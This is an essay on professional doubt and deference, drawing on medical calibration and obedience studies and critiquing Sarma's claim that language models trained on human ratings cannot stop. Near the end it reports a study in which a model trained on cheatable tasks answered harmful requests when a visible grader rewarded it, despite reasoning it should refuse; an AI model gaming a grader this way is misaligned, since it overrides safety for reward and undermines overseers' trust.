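| 10 of the unfamiliar ones | 85 | 10 | 95 |
| All 20 unfamiliar ones | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 20 of the familiar ones | 120 | 20 | 140 |
| All 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Passing on the right twenty calls saves 70 units, compared with only 6 for twenty chosen at random. Most of the benefit therefore comes from discrimination, the ability to be less confident in the cases one gets wrong than in those one gets right. If the haematologist passes on twenty familiar calls, he does worse than if he had passed on none.

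Good calibration can't replace discrimination. The haematologist is right on 87 of the hundred calls, so he would be perfectly calibrated if he said he was 87% sure every time, but this would not help him choose which calls to pass on. Since 87% is below the threshold, he would have to pass on all of them, at a cost of 100.

Now suppose he feels 99% sure on the familiar calls and 93% sure on the unfamiliar ones. He is badly overconfident, and he will answer everything because both figures are above 90%. But he is always less confident on the calls he is more likely to get wrong. If somebody showed him his record, he could start passing whenever he felt less than 95% sure, and his total loss would fall from 130 to 60. This feedback wouldn't help a man who felt 87% sure about everything until he learned to tell the calls apart.

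In this example, too much caution does little harm. Passing an unfamiliar call to a colleague reduces the loss by 3.5 units on average, while passing on a familiar one increases it by half a unit. He could pass on seven familiar calls for every unfamiliar one and still break even. This assumes that somebody better is available. If passing on a call caused a loss of more than 4.5 units, as it might at night in a hospital with no other haematologist, he should answer even the unfamiliar calls. The loss from passing on a call also has to include any mistakes the colleague is likely to make.

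### Why the feeling of confidence misleads

Fraundorf and colleagues report that psychologists have generally rejected the idea that people can directly read off how well they know something. People infer it from clues, such as how easily information comes to mind and how much of it does, whether or not it is right. In some experiments, people expected to remember material better if it was in larger type or played at a higher volume, though neither affected what they remembered.

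How much comes to mind quickly on a subject is usually a good clue to how much a person knows about it. The clue fails when a wrong answer comes just as quickly. On some very hard questions, most people give the same wrong answer, and the more confident they are, the less likely they are to be right. Experienced doctors may be prone to this mistake, because the correct diagnosis so often occurs to them at once that they may also trust a wrong one that comes as quickly.

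People also underestimate how much they will forget. A haematologist who knew the exceptions for patients with kidney disease when he qualified may still feel he knows them after forgetting them. Looking things up can make this worse. Several studies have found that people mistake information they have just found online for something they already knew, although other researchers have not always replicated this.

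Someone who doesn't know enough to answer a question often doesn't know enough to check the answer either. Fraundorf and colleagues give the example of an algebra student who has learned the wrong rule for factoring equations. When she checks her wrong answer with the same rule, it looks right. They use this to explain the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that the people who perform worst at something often overrate themselves the most. This is a problem for anyone who relies on advisers to disclose their own limits, because the least competent advisers may be the least likely to do so.

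Doctors also get poor feedback. A patient with a wrong diagnosis may recover anyway, go to another hospital or die, and in each case the doctor may never learn of the mistake. Warning doctors about their biases may not be enough, since Fraundorf and colleagues conclude that explicit instruction doesn't always remove them.

### How well people do on tests

Studies that use short questions with definite answers mostly find that people can tell, to some extent, when they are likely to be wrong. Eva and Regehr, in *Knowing When to Look It Up*, found that people took longer over questions they got wrong and avoided questions they would probably have missed. When people could choose between subjects, the order they chose made sense given how well they did in each.

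Eva and Regehr have argued that doctors need to recognise the cases in which they should slow down, and rarely need to rate their own overall ability. The haematologist's hundred calls fit this view, since knowing that he was right 87% of the time would not have helped him much. Fraundorf and colleagues think doctors probably need both kinds of knowledge, because a doctor deciding whether to take a course on hypertension has to know whether she is good enough at treating it.

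In an experiment by Agrawal, Norman and Eva, medical students decided whether to attempt or defer each multiple-choice question. Their decisions matched their chances of success well. When they later reviewed the questions, they spent an average of 8.3 seconds on those they had got wrong and 4.0 seconds on those they had got right. They paid particular attention to questions where they had misjudged themselves.

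A much larger study was done at the Charité hospital in Berlin, where medical students in every semester take the same test of 200 multiple-choice questions. For each answer, students say whether they are very sure, fairly sure or guessing. Kämmer, Hautz and März (2020), in *Self-monitoring accuracy does not increase throughout undergraduate medical education*, analysed about 394,000 answers from 2,498 students. The students were right 86% of the time when very sure, 61% when fairly sure and 41% when guessing. Choosing at random would have been right 22.5% of the time, so the students had some knowledge even when they said they were guessing.

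The test's scoring makes it possible to compare these results with the threshold formula. A student who is very or fairly sure gains a point for a right answer and loses one for a wrong answer, while a guess scores nothing either way. A student should therefore call an answer a guess if it is less than 50% likely to be right. On average, the students' labels were on the correct side of that line, at 61% and 41%. But the haematologist with his hundred calls needed to be 90% likely to be right, and even the answers that students were very sure of fell short of that.

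Kämmer and colleagues expected older students to judge their own answers better because they knew more. Students got 57% of their answers right in the second semester and 71% in the tenth, but their confidence rose on right and wrong answers alike, so the gap between the two hardly changed. On a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (very sure), tenth-semester students averaged 0.52 on their wrong answers, and second-semester students averaged 0.54 on their right ones. Someone going only by confidence could hardly have told a senior student's mistake from a junior student's correct answer.

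The study compared different students in the same month rather than following the same students for five years, and the test didn't count towards their grades. Kämmer and colleagues left out students who seemed not to be trying, but the results were similar with those students included. More experience may not help either. Kämmer and colleagues mention an earlier study by Friedman (not the philosopher) that compared final-year students, trainee doctors and consultants in internal medicine. Calibration followed a U-shaped curve as training increased, rather than improving steadily.

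### How well doctors do with cases

Doctors have more trouble judging their own diagnoses. *Bold and Wrong*, an article from the medical malpractice insurer CRICO, describes the best-known experiment, by Meyer and colleagues in 2013. They gave 118 American general internists four written cases, two easier and two harder. The doctors received each case in stages, from the patient's history to a test that should have settled the diagnosis. At each stage, they listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

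They got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence, out of 10, was 7.2 on the easier cases and 6.4 on the harder ones. A rating of 6.4 doesn't quite mean they were 64% sure, so it is hard to say exactly how overconfident they were. But their confidence fell by less than one point while their accuracy fell to about a tenth of its earlier level, so their confidence can't have been a good guide to which cases they should pass on.

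Doctors who felt more confident asked for fewer additional tests. On harder cases, the doctors wanted to consult more reference materials, but CRICO reports that they mostly didn't ask for more tests or consultations.

Four cases are a small sample, however, and nearly everyone missed the harder two. Those two may have been like the general-knowledge questions on which most people confidently give the same wrong answer. If so, the experiment shows how doctors do on unusually misleading cases, and they may do better on the cases they usually see.

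Other studies give mixed results. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which 113 trainees in internal medicine reached right diagnoses faster than wrong ones and were considerably more confident in them, by an average of 0.89 standard deviations. Hesitation was therefore a useful sign that these trainees might be wrong.

In *Comparison of physician and artificial intelligence-based symptom checker diagnostic accuracy*, rheumatologists listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 42% of case assessments. On average, they put their chance of being right at 61% when the correct diagnosis was on their list and at 55% when it wasn't. That difference of six percentage points is too small for them to judge from their confidence which patients to send to someone else.

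Doctors in the international study *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* were very confident in both their right and wrong diagnoses, and spent about the same time on both. Most were working outside their main field, where doctors most need to notice that they should ask somebody. By contrast, primary care doctors and medical students diagnosing ear infections in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* were more confident about the condition they identified more accurately. The most experienced participants were the most accurate and the most confident.

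Professionals seem fairly good at telling what they know from what they do not when a problem is of a kind they see often, and poor at it when the problem is rare, misleading or outside their field. We would expect this if people judge their knowledge by how easily answers come to mind. The hundred phone calls may therefore overstate the haematologist's ability to notice what he does not know, because the calls he needs to recognise are the unfamiliar ones.

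All this evidence shares a weakness. As *The diagnostic certainty levels of junior clinicians* points out, researchers have mostly measured doctors' certainty with written cases, simulations or questionnaires after the event. A doctor with a real patient has more to lose from a mistake, which should make her more cautious. But she also has less time, and a colleague may think less of her for asking.

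### Surgeons who slow down

A surgeon in the middle of an operation usually can't withhold judgment, but she can slow down and think. *Slowing down when you should* (2007) argues that a critical part of expertise is judging when to switch from automatic work to slower, more deliberate thinking. *The medical pause* describes three levels of control that doctors move between. An experienced emergency doctor treats a heart in ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm that stops it pumping blood, almost without thinking. For a less routine task, such as inserting a central line, she might follow written steps. If the problem is new to her, she has to reason it out from what she knows.

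In *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room*, Moulton, Regehr and colleagues (2010) studied what this change looks like in practice. They interviewed 28 surgeons for an hour each and observed five liver, pancreas and bile duct surgeons for 147 hours over 29 operations. The surgeons slowed down and concentrated harder when something unusual or difficult came up. *The process of slowing down in clinical reasoning during ultrasound consultations* later looked for the same behaviour in radiologists, because its authors knew of no earlier study of how doctors slow down while making a diagnosis.

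This research is good evidence, from real operations, that professionals can stop and think. But it can't show how often they fail to do so. Surgeons can describe the times they slowed down, but a surgeon who missed a warning and carried on may not know there was anything to describe. The damage comes from these missed warnings, as it does from the calls the haematologist answered but should have passed on.

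Stopping to think doesn't guarantee a better answer. In earlier experiments, doctors sometimes found and corrected their mistakes when a researcher made them reflect. Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2015), in *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors*, let doctors decide when to reconsider a diagnosis, and concluded that a second look is not enough. One likely reason is that a doctor who doesn't know about a disease won't think of it however long she reflects, so she would do better to ask someone who knows about it.

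### Doubts without a percentage

The threshold formula needs a probability of being right, and some professional questions don't have one. Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Quantification*, give the example of a patient who keeps coming back with vague, changing complaints that might be signs of abuse at home. The doctor is unsure whether to ask about this directly and what to write in the notes, since either could put the patient at risk. With more information, she might learn whether abuse is taking place, but not necessarily how to respond, because competent people can interpret the same situation differently and professional standards on such matters are still changing.

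Delacroix and colleagues distinguish this kind of uncertainty from a gap in knowledge. They warn that professionals who try to express it as a percentage may stop noticing the details that made them uneasy. They probably overstate the contrast. The doctor needs to know how likely abuse is before deciding whether to ask, and a rough probability could help. But no probability of abuse would settle how much risk she may take with the patient's safety to find out.

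The haematologist makes a judgment of this kind when he weighs the risk of stroke against the risk of bleeding. He may feel sure, but like the ethics consultant, he has no record of right and wrong answers to check that feeling against. He can still look for other reasons to hold back, for example by asking himself whether a colleague would weigh the two risks differently, or whether he would change his mind if he met the patient.

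Researchers need to know the correct answers to measure how well someone's confidence matches their accuracy, so they have tested professionals on diagnoses and exam questions. These results can't show how well professionals recognise the limits of their judgment about what should be done.

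## How doubt is passed on or lost between colleagues

If the haematologist notices that he is unsure about a two-day pause, his doubt protects the patient only if he mentions it, the family doctor understands how unsure he is, and she acts on it. Advisers may hide their doubt, listeners may misread it, and people who share it may still do as they are told.

### Why advisers hide doubt

Advice can differ from what the adviser privately thinks, partly because advisers consider what the other person wants to hear and partly because they have to keep the message simple (Van Zant, 2021). The haematologist might say "two days" because the family doctor clearly wants a number to give her patient.

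He may also worry about his reputation. Backus and Little (2018) analyse a mathematical model of experts who want to look competent. Incompetent experts lack an answer more often than competent ones, so an expert who says "I don't know" looks less competent, while one who bluffs may turn out to be right. In the model, checking the experts' answers afterwards is never enough to make uninformed experts admit their ignorance. The results are more hopeful when Backus and Little take into account how difficult the problem is. This makes sense for the phone call, because if the family doctor knows that PAUSE excluded patients with very poor kidney function, she will take "I don't know" only as a sign that the haematologist has read the study.

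### What two people gain by sharing their confidence

In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) measured how much two people gain by discussing how sure they are. Pairs of participants saw two displays, each showing six striped patches for 85 milliseconds. One patch had slightly higher contrast than the rest, and each participant chose the display they thought contained it. If the two disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer.

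The researchers calculated each person's sensitivity, s, from how sharply their answers changed as the difference in contrast grew. The model that fitted the results best predicts the sensitivity of the pair:

s<sub>pair</sub> = (s<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub>) / √2

In this model, a person's confidence depends on the contrast difference they perceived, divided by the random noise in their vision. The pair adds the two resulting numbers and bases its decision on the total. This adds their sensitivities together, but it also increases the noise. After the division, each number has one unit of noise, and two independent units combine to make √2.

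A pair does better than its better member only if the weaker one has more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the better one's sensitivity. If their sensitivities are 1 and 0.8, the pair reaches 1.27, but if the weaker partner has only 0.3, the pair reaches 0.92, which is worse than the better partner alone. This threshold applies even when both report their confidence accurately, because the weaker partner's reported confidence contains less information but just as much noise.

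Fifteen pairs with similar abilities outperformed their better members. In another experiment, the researchers secretly made the display harder to see for one partner on some trials, and the advantage disappeared. When one partner had less than about 40% of the other's sensitivity, most joint results were worse than the better partner's own. In two further experiments, pairs who could tell each other only their choices did no better than their better member, even though they learned the right answer after every trial. Pairs who could talk freely outperformed their better member even if they never learned the right answers.

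A family doctor may well have less than 40% of a haematologist's sensitivity on questions about clotting. If so, she should follow him when they disagree rather than go with whoever feels surer, which gives some support to the preemption view. But Bahrami and colleagues also considered pairs who share what they saw and how reliable it was, not only how confident they are. Such a pair's sensitivity would be √(s<sub>1</sub>² + s<sub>2</sub>²), which is never lower than the better partner's. If the partners' sensitivities were 1 and 0.3, the pair's would be 1.04. The family doctor therefore helps more by telling the haematologist that the patient had a nosebleed for an hour than by telling him that she feels uneasy. Judging striped patches is very different from practising medicine, though, and Bahrami and colleagues leave open whether the 40% limit applies to other tasks.

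In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) obtained the same benefit without conversation, by pairing people's answers afterwards and always taking the more confident one. However, people were more confident in answers that more of the others would also give, whether or not those answers were correct. When most participants were wrong, taking the more confident answer did worse than relying on the better individual. So if a patient's symptoms mislead most doctors, two colleagues who compare their confidence may just settle on the mistake faster.

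### How listeners judge confident advisers

The family doctor also has to interpret what the haematologist says. According to research cited in *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence*, the same expression of confidence can stand for very different degrees of uncertainty in different people. "Fairly sure" might mean 95% certain from a cautious specialist and 70% from a bold one. The doctor can learn what a particular haematologist means by it over ten years of phone calls, but not if each call goes to whoever is on duty.

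*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) tests whether people simply believe whoever sounds surest. In one experiment, as the British Psychological Society describes it, participants first found a confident witness to a car accident more credible than an unconfident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident witness more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy only until they see how well a person's confidence matches the facts.

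In *Cheap talk and credibility* (2013), Sah, Moore and MacCoun found much the same with advisers. Accurate advisers benefited from showing confidence, while confident but inaccurate ones had little credibility. But in *Unconvinced but Persuaded* (2011), Sah and MacCoun argue that people fall back on confidence when it takes too much effort to check how well someone's confidence matches their accuracy.

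In the anticoagulant case, a family doctor would find it hard to check the haematologist's advice against her patients' outcomes. About 3% of the PAUSE patients who took apixaban and had a high-risk operation suffered a major bleed. If she asked about ten such patients a year, she would see a bleed roughly once every three years, and she couldn't tell whether a different plan would have prevented it. So a haematologist who always sounds certain could keep his good reputation with her for his whole career.

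### Following a specialist's bad advice

Listeners may have their own doubts and still act on the advice. Stoffel, Spencer and colleagues (2024), in *Herding-like behaviour in medical decision making*, gave 475 English family doctors two written cases. One patient was a 70-year-old who had trouble sleeping, and the other was a 27-year-old woman with a cough. Guidelines recommended no medication for either. The researchers randomly assigned doctors to read that a specialist recommended a drug, that a fellow family doctor recommended it, or no recommendation at all. The percentages who prescribed were:

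| Who recommended the drug | Sleeping tablets | Antibiotics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A specialist | 73.8% | 24.0% |
| Nobody | 55.6% | 12.4% |
| A fellow family doctor | 36.6% | 10.1% |

Assuming the specialist's advice put nobody off prescribing, it led about 41% of the doctors who would otherwise have withheld sleeping tablets to prescribe them, and about 13% of those who would have withheld antibiotics. A fellow family doctor's recommendation made doctors less likely to prescribe sleeping tablets and had no clear effect on whether they prescribed antibiotics, so they weren't simply copying colleagues.

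Doctors who read the specialist's advice about antibiotics found the decision harder than those who read none, but didn't report putting more effort into it. Some of them had presumably noticed that the advice conflicted with what they knew. The doctors had no real patient and no way to ask the specialist for reasons, so they might have been more careful on an actual phone call with a specialist.

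### Nurses and telephone orders

Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes the best-known study of whether hospital staff act on their doubts. A man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital and told each of them to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, twice the maximum daily dose on its label. None of the nurses had met him, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and hospital rules did not allow telephone orders for medication. All but one of the nurses went to give the drug, which was a harmless placebo, and a hidden observer stopped them.

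When the researchers interviewed the 21 nurses afterwards, about half had not noticed that the dose was too high. The rest assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe, so they deferred to the doctor's judgment as well as obeying the order. The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by phone and became annoyed if anyone refused. Of 33 nurses and nursing students at another hospital who only read about the situation, 31 said they would have refused.

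Rank and Jacobson got a very different result in 1977. Only 2 of the 18 nurses they telephoned prepared to give an overdose. Their caller used the name of a real doctor whom the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, and the nurses were free to consult colleagues. A nurse who knows Valium is more likely to realise that the dose is dangerous. If she knows the doctor, she can ring him back, and a colleague can tell her whether her worry is reasonable before she contradicts him. Rank and Jacobson changed all three conditions at once, so their study can't show which mattered most. The familiar drug probably made a large difference, since half of Hofling's compliant nurses had no doubt to act on.

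Many clinicians follow wrong orders. Simply Psychology reports a 2020 simulation in which a senior doctor working with the researchers gave 48 teams a wrong drug order during the resuscitation of a child, and 24 teams followed it. In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, Violato, Witschen and colleagues (2021) had trainee paramedics and respiratory therapists assist an actor playing a senior anaesthetist, who kept failing to get a breathing tube into a mannequin. Thirty-eight of the 59 students challenged him directly. Some of the others may have hinted at the problem, but the researchers didn't count questions or suggestions as challenges. The students had practised speaking up in class about two weeks earlier.

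Even a pretended difference in rank can discourage people from challenging a decision. In *Facing hierarchy*, trainee obstetricians took part in a simulation in which their supervisor endorsed a wrong decision. The trainees knew that a more senior trainee was playing the supervisor, yet one explained that they had not challenged her because she was staff and they were still in training.

The family doctor is freer than any of these people, since the haematologist can't give her orders. But like Hofling's nurses, she may be talking to a stranger about a drug she doesn't know well, with nobody else to ask.

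### Second opinions

When a clinician does act on a doubt, it can make a large difference. *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017) compares the referral and final diagnoses of 286 patients whom primary care clinicians referred to an American medical centre. The two diagnoses were the same in 12% of cases. In 66% the final diagnosis was a more precise version of the original, and in 21% it was distinctly different. Patients in this last group also cost significantly more to investigate and treat.

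The study doesn't show that primary care clinicians get a fifth of all their diagnoses wrong. According to the Mayo Clinic, where it took place, all of the patients had been referred from primary care to its General Internal Medicine Division, and clinicians often refer patients because they are unsure what is wrong. The sample therefore can't show how often clinicians are wrong when they feel sure and don't refer the patient. The study also treats the final diagnosis as correct, although the second group of doctors could have been mistaken too.

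### Two opinions from the same source

If two haematologists both recommend two days, the family doctor may feel much more confident than if only one had. Whether that confidence is justified depends on how the second reached his answer. Suppose each gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right, and she has no idea of the answer herself. If they judge independently, both will be right on 64% of questions (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so when they agree, they are right 64 times out of 68, or 94% of the time.

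If the second haematologist simply repeats what the first one said, they will always agree and be right only 80% of the time. If he copies half the time and thinks for himself otherwise, both will be right on 72% of questions and both wrong on 12%, so when they agree, they will be right 86% of the time. When they agree, the family doctor hears the same two answers whether or not the second haematologist copied the first.

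This can happen even if neither copies the other. If both learned the two-day schedule from PAUSE, their agreement shows that both remember it correctly. It is not evidence that the schedule suits a patient whose kidney function would have excluded her from the study, and both could easily be wrong about her for the same reason. A kidney specialist who knows how slowly such patients clear drugs might be a more useful second adviser than another haematologist, even if he knows less about clotting.

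The nurse practitioner in *Warren v. Dinter* seems to have overlooked this when she said that two physicians had changed her mind, since the second had only agreed with the first one's explanation. The second physician might have been a better check if she had heard only the symptoms and test results and had to explain them herself.

This suggests that the family doctor should describe the patient to a second haematologist before telling him what the first one advised. Once he has given his own opinion, she can share that advice and ask what he thinks of the reasons for it.

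### Case conferences

In a case conference, several professionals discuss a patient. A surgeon, a haematologist and a kidney specialist could discover in five minutes that the usual schedule doesn't fit the patient. Any of them could raise the doubt, but those who speak late have already heard the others' opinions.

Trainees often go along with what others appear to have done. *Experiences of pressure to conform in postgraduate medical education* describes a simulation in which most medical students inserted a needle into the wrong place in a knee after seeing needle holes there. In another experiment, most medical and nursing students reported inaccurate vital signs, such as pulse, after hearing people working with the researchers report the same values.

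The same thing can happen in a meeting without any pressure to conform. The second speaker may reasonably give the first speaker's opinion some weight. If the third then treats both opinions as independent, she counts part of the first one twice. *Asynchrony rescues statistically optimal group decisions from information cascades through emergent leaders*, a study of mathematical models of groups, calls this kind of updating "naive" because it neglects correlations between the opinions. By the time the most junior person speaks, five colleagues may all seem to agree, though only one of them has worked out an answer.

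One remedy is for everyone to write down an answer before the discussion starts. Participants in Bahrami and colleagues' experiments similarly had to choose individually before they talked. Bringing professionals together alone does not guarantee better care. Violato and colleagues note that studies of collaboration between health professions have found mixed results for patients.

### Letting anyone stop a procedure

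A person who raises a doubt in a meeting has to persuade others before anything changes. Some hospitals avoid this by letting any member of an operating team halt a procedure until someone has dealt with the concern.

Letting anyone in an operating theatre stop the operation could help the team catch more mistakes. Suppose each of five people has a 40% chance of noticing a particular mistake, independently of the others. If only the surgeon can stop the operation, the team will catch the mistake 40% of the time. If anyone can, the team will catch it 92% of the time, because all five will miss it only 8% of the time (0.6 to the fifth power). But false alarms will also be more common. If each person wrongly halts 2% of sound operations, the team will interrupt nearly 10% of them. That is worth accepting if an interruption takes a minute and the mistake would be to remove the wrong kidney, but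 less clearly so if the patient is bleeding.

But people may not use the authority they have. Hofling's nurses had written rules that entitled them to refuse, but the rules made hardly any difference. ISMP's *Resolving human conflicts when questions about the safety of medical orders arise* (2008), an article in an American medication safety newsletter, describes how staff often hold back concerns about a drug, and offers a guideline for nurses and pharmacists who suspect that an order could harm a patient. Violato and colleagues report that attempts to encourage speaking up have had inconsistent results. In their own experiment, having some students first write about the harm that could follow if they stayed silent did not significantly change how many of them challenged the anaesthetist.

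The calculation also assumes that all five people watch as carefully as they would alone. They may not, since each knows that four others are watching.

### When each relies on the other to stop

Suppose the haematologist is busy and forgets to ask about the patient's kidneys. The patient's creatinine clearance is 20, too low for the PAUSE schedule to apply. He assumes the family doctor would have mentioned anything so unusual. The family doctor has the result on her screen but doesn't know it matters, and assumes he would have asked if it did. He says "two days", and she passes this on. The surgeon sees a plan that a family doctor and a specialist have agreed on, and has no reason to question it. The patient may then arrive for her operation with too much of the drug still in her blood.

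Both doctors can suspend judgment, as Sarma requires, and either might have done so when deciding alone, but neither does because each counts on the other to notice a problem. This can happen without any difference in seniority, and it may be more likely between colleagues who think highly of each other. It is hard to detect because the two never disagree and the call seems to have gone well.

Two doctors who defer to each other can be less safe than one working alone. Suppose a doctor working alone would miss a problem 20% of the time. If two doctors each checked just as carefully, and their misses were independent, both would miss it only 4% of the time. But if each relaxed because of the other and missed it half the time, still independently, both would miss it 25% of the time, which is worse than one careful doctor. The second doctor helps only if each misses less than about 45% of problems,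 since 0.45 × 0.45 is roughly 0.2.

The family doctor is also likely to feel safer than she is. Imagine a thousand patients, fifty of whom have kidney function too poor for the usual schedule. If the haematologist always checked and caught 80% of these, he would raise the problem for forty patients and say nothing about the other 960, of whom ten would have it. When he said nothing, the chance of a problem would therefore be about 1% instead of 5%. But if he says nothing because he is relying on her to mention it, the chance is still 5%, and she can't tell from the call whether he has checked.

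The two doctors can avoid this by agreeing who will check what, as a German surgeon and anaesthetist must when a danger involves both their fields. On the phone, each need only say what they have assumed. If the haematologist says, "Two days, as long as her clearance is at least 25," the family doctor knows that he hasn't checked the clearance and that she has to.

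## The argument that deferral requires a capacity to stop

If the family doctor typed her question about apixaban into an AI system instead of phoning the haematologist, she might get the same answer, two days, without being asked about the patient's kidneys. Sarma argues in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that the doctor could not legitimately defer to this answer even if it was right, because nothing in the system could have stopped it from answering. The paper is a preprint, and nobody seems to have published a reply.

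### Training on human ratings

The argument is about language models, which are AI systems trained to continue text, and it depends on how developers train them. Sarma describes three stages. First, developers train the model to predict the next word in a huge collection of writing. At this point it would continue the doctor's question with whatever usually follows such questions, true or not. Second, people compare alternative answers and mark the ones they prefer, and developers use these judgments to train a separate program, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score predicting how much people would like it. Third, developers adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

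An answer can be accurate but curt, or friendly but wrong. The reward model has to combine these qualities into one number because the adjustment procedure needs a single quantity to increase. Sarma considers this the decisive step because it puts accuracy and pleasing the user on the same scale.

Developers usually also penalise the model for moving too far from the way it wrote before the last stage. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result of the training is to give each answer a probability in proportion to

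old probability × e<sup>score/β</sup>

Suppose the model used to answer "two days" 90% of the time and "I can't say without her kidney results" 10% of the time, and the cautious answer scores higher by 3β. Since e³ is about 20, the odds of the cautious answer become 0.1 × 20 to 0.9, so the model now gives it about 69% of the time. The model therefore doesn't always produce the highest-scoring answer, although Sarma sometimes claims it does. Sarma replies that a system that picks a lower-scoring answer by chance still hasn't stopped for the reason that going on was impermissible. The formula also partly supports Sarma, because no finite difference in score reduces an answer's probability to zero.

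### Boundaries and an alarm

According to Sarma, norms can govern a person, machine or institution only if it meets two conditions. The first, Incommensurability, is that it treats some boundaries as fixed, so that no gain is large enough to justify crossing them. A haematologist meets this condition if he won't recommend a plan he has no grounds for, however much the caller wants one. The second, Apophatic Responsiveness, is that it has an alarm that halts its processing when such a boundary is under threat. Sarma counts anything that meets both conditions as a genuine agent and anything else, however sophisticated, as an instrument.

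Sarma's incommensurability condition only rules out trading away certain boundaries. The term usually has a different meaning. McCay, for example, uses it for values so different in kind that no single metric can compare them. If Sarma's condition ruled out comparing harms on a single scale, no haematologist would meet it, because doctors routinely compare bleeds with strokes, and the threshold formula of Djulbegovic and colleagues puts both on one scale.

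Even these boundaries need not be absolute. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė et al., 2026) argues that a norm stops some gains from counting as reasons at all, though it may still give way to another norm. A doctor may break a patient's confidence to prevent serious harm, but finishing her clinic early is no reason to break it. This is more plausible than calling the boundaries "non-negotiable", as Sarma does. The argument draws on the work of Raz, who also inspired the preemption view.

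### Why the alarm is not supposed to reason

Sarma argues that the alarm must interrupt the thinker directly, as pain makes someone pull their hand off a hot stove, rather than work by inference. Anything that thinks has limited attention, energy and computing power, so it will sometimes go wrong under load and needs a way to detect this. A haematologist trying to work out at the end of a night shift whether he is too tired to give advice would have to use the same tired brain. To be sure he had judged his tiredness correctly, he would have to check that judgment, then check the check, without end. Similarly, in engineering, a watchdog timer restarts a computer when its software hangs, without working out what went wrong.

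The regress is a problem only if the check has to be certain. Suppose tiredness would lead the haematologist to give bad advice on ten calls, and his tired self-check catches 60% of them, leaving four. A second check that catches 60% of those would leave fewer than two. He never reaches zero, but he is much safer, and he can stop checking when it is no longer worth the effort. An alarm that works without reasoning, such as pain, can't guarantee safety either, since people with nerve damage burn their hands without feeling it. If an unchecked reflex can end the series of checks, it is unclear why an unchecked inference can't.

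A better conclusion would be that a check should still work when the thing it checks fails. For example, a hospital could forbid doctors to give advice after twelve hours on duty, a limit measured by a clock that their tiredness would not affect.

Pain is also a poor model for the doubt an adviser needs. The haematologist has to know that PAUSE excluded patients with a creatinine clearance of 20 to notice that the two-day schedule may not suit one. People also use clues to infer how well they know something, so if an inference can't serve as the alarm, most human doubt can't either.

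Sarma could reply that the haematologist isn't aware of any inference and just feels uneasy and stops. But Sarma allows that ordinary brain processes may explain how an alarm signal arises, and insists only that acting on it must not involve weighing costs and benefits. If brain processes can compute the signal from clues, a trained network might be able to do so too. The argument then depends on whether such a network could treat the signal as a reason to stop, whatever it might gain by continuing.

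### One score for everything

Sarma thinks it could not. For example, if accuracy adds 100 points to an answer's score and user satisfaction adds 10, a system that maximises the total will give up accuracy once doing so adds 101 points of satisfaction.

But if satisfaction can never add more than 10 points, the accurate answer always scores higher. So when two values share one scale, whether the less important one can outweigh the other depends on whether there is a limit to how much it can add. Sarma could fairly answer that nobody sets such limits in practice, since the reward model learns its numbers from what the raters happened to like.

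Trade-offs also return when an answer is only probably accurate. With a limit of 10 points, the system would still choose the more pleasing of two answers if that answer was less than 10 percentage points more likely to be wrong. But every adviser accepts some risk of error. A haematologist who put accuracy before everything else would never commit to a plan, because he could always be wrong.

Developers can also rank objectives, so that a system considers satisfaction only when two answers are equally accurate. Sarma objects that such a system must at some point stop pursuing accuracy and turn to satisfaction, and that it therefore still trades one for the other. This objection holds for practical methods, which, as Baum and colleagues note, pursue the higher objective only within a tolerance, but not for a strict ranking, where satisfaction only breaks ties. Baum and colleagues object instead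 that a strict ranking sets the same priorities in every situation, whereas a doctor's duty of confidentiality takes priority in some situations but not in others.

Sarma also claims that a maximising system can't stop, because it just moves on to the next best option. But the best option may be to say "I don't know". In the hundred phone calls, a haematologist who only maximised the expected benefit would say "I don't know" on any call where he was less than 90% sure. The family doctor would get the protection she needs, even though he stopped because of a calculation.

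Suppose, though, that he also values the caller's gratitude, which raises his gain from a correct answer from 1 unit to 9, while a wrong answer still loses him 9. His threshold falls to 9 / (9 + 9), or one half, and he starts answering the unfamiliar calls, on which he is right only 55% of the time. The patients are in just as much danger as before. An adviser who refused to count gratitude as a reason would still pass these calls on, and Sarma's argument about trading is right in this respect.

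Language models sometimes behave like the haematologist who values gratitude. Baum and colleagues describe a model that was trained on tasks where it could earn reward by cheating. The model had already learned to refuse harmful requests. When a visible grader rewarded answering them, it answered 29% of the time, compared with 0.7% before training on these tasks, even though it wrote in its reasoning that it should refuse.

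Sarma's medical example of a traded boundary is *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a federal lawsuit in Minnesota. The plaintiffs allege that the insurer used an algorithm to cut short patients' care against their doctors' advice. Sarma treats this allegation as fact, presenting it as a case of statistical pattern-matching overriding patients' welfare. The example also doesn't fit the argument well. The algorithm forecast how long patients would need care and was not a language model trained on human ratings. If the allegation is true, people at the insurer decided to let the forecast override the doctors.

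### Whether a trained model pursues reward

Sarma's proof applies to systems in which maximising an objective determines every internal step and every output. Its conclusion follows almost by definition for such systems. The description of a language model's training doesn't settle whether it is one of them. When the doctor types in her question, the reward model is normally not running. Training has changed how likely the language model calculates each possible next word to be, but the software picks a word without looking up a score.

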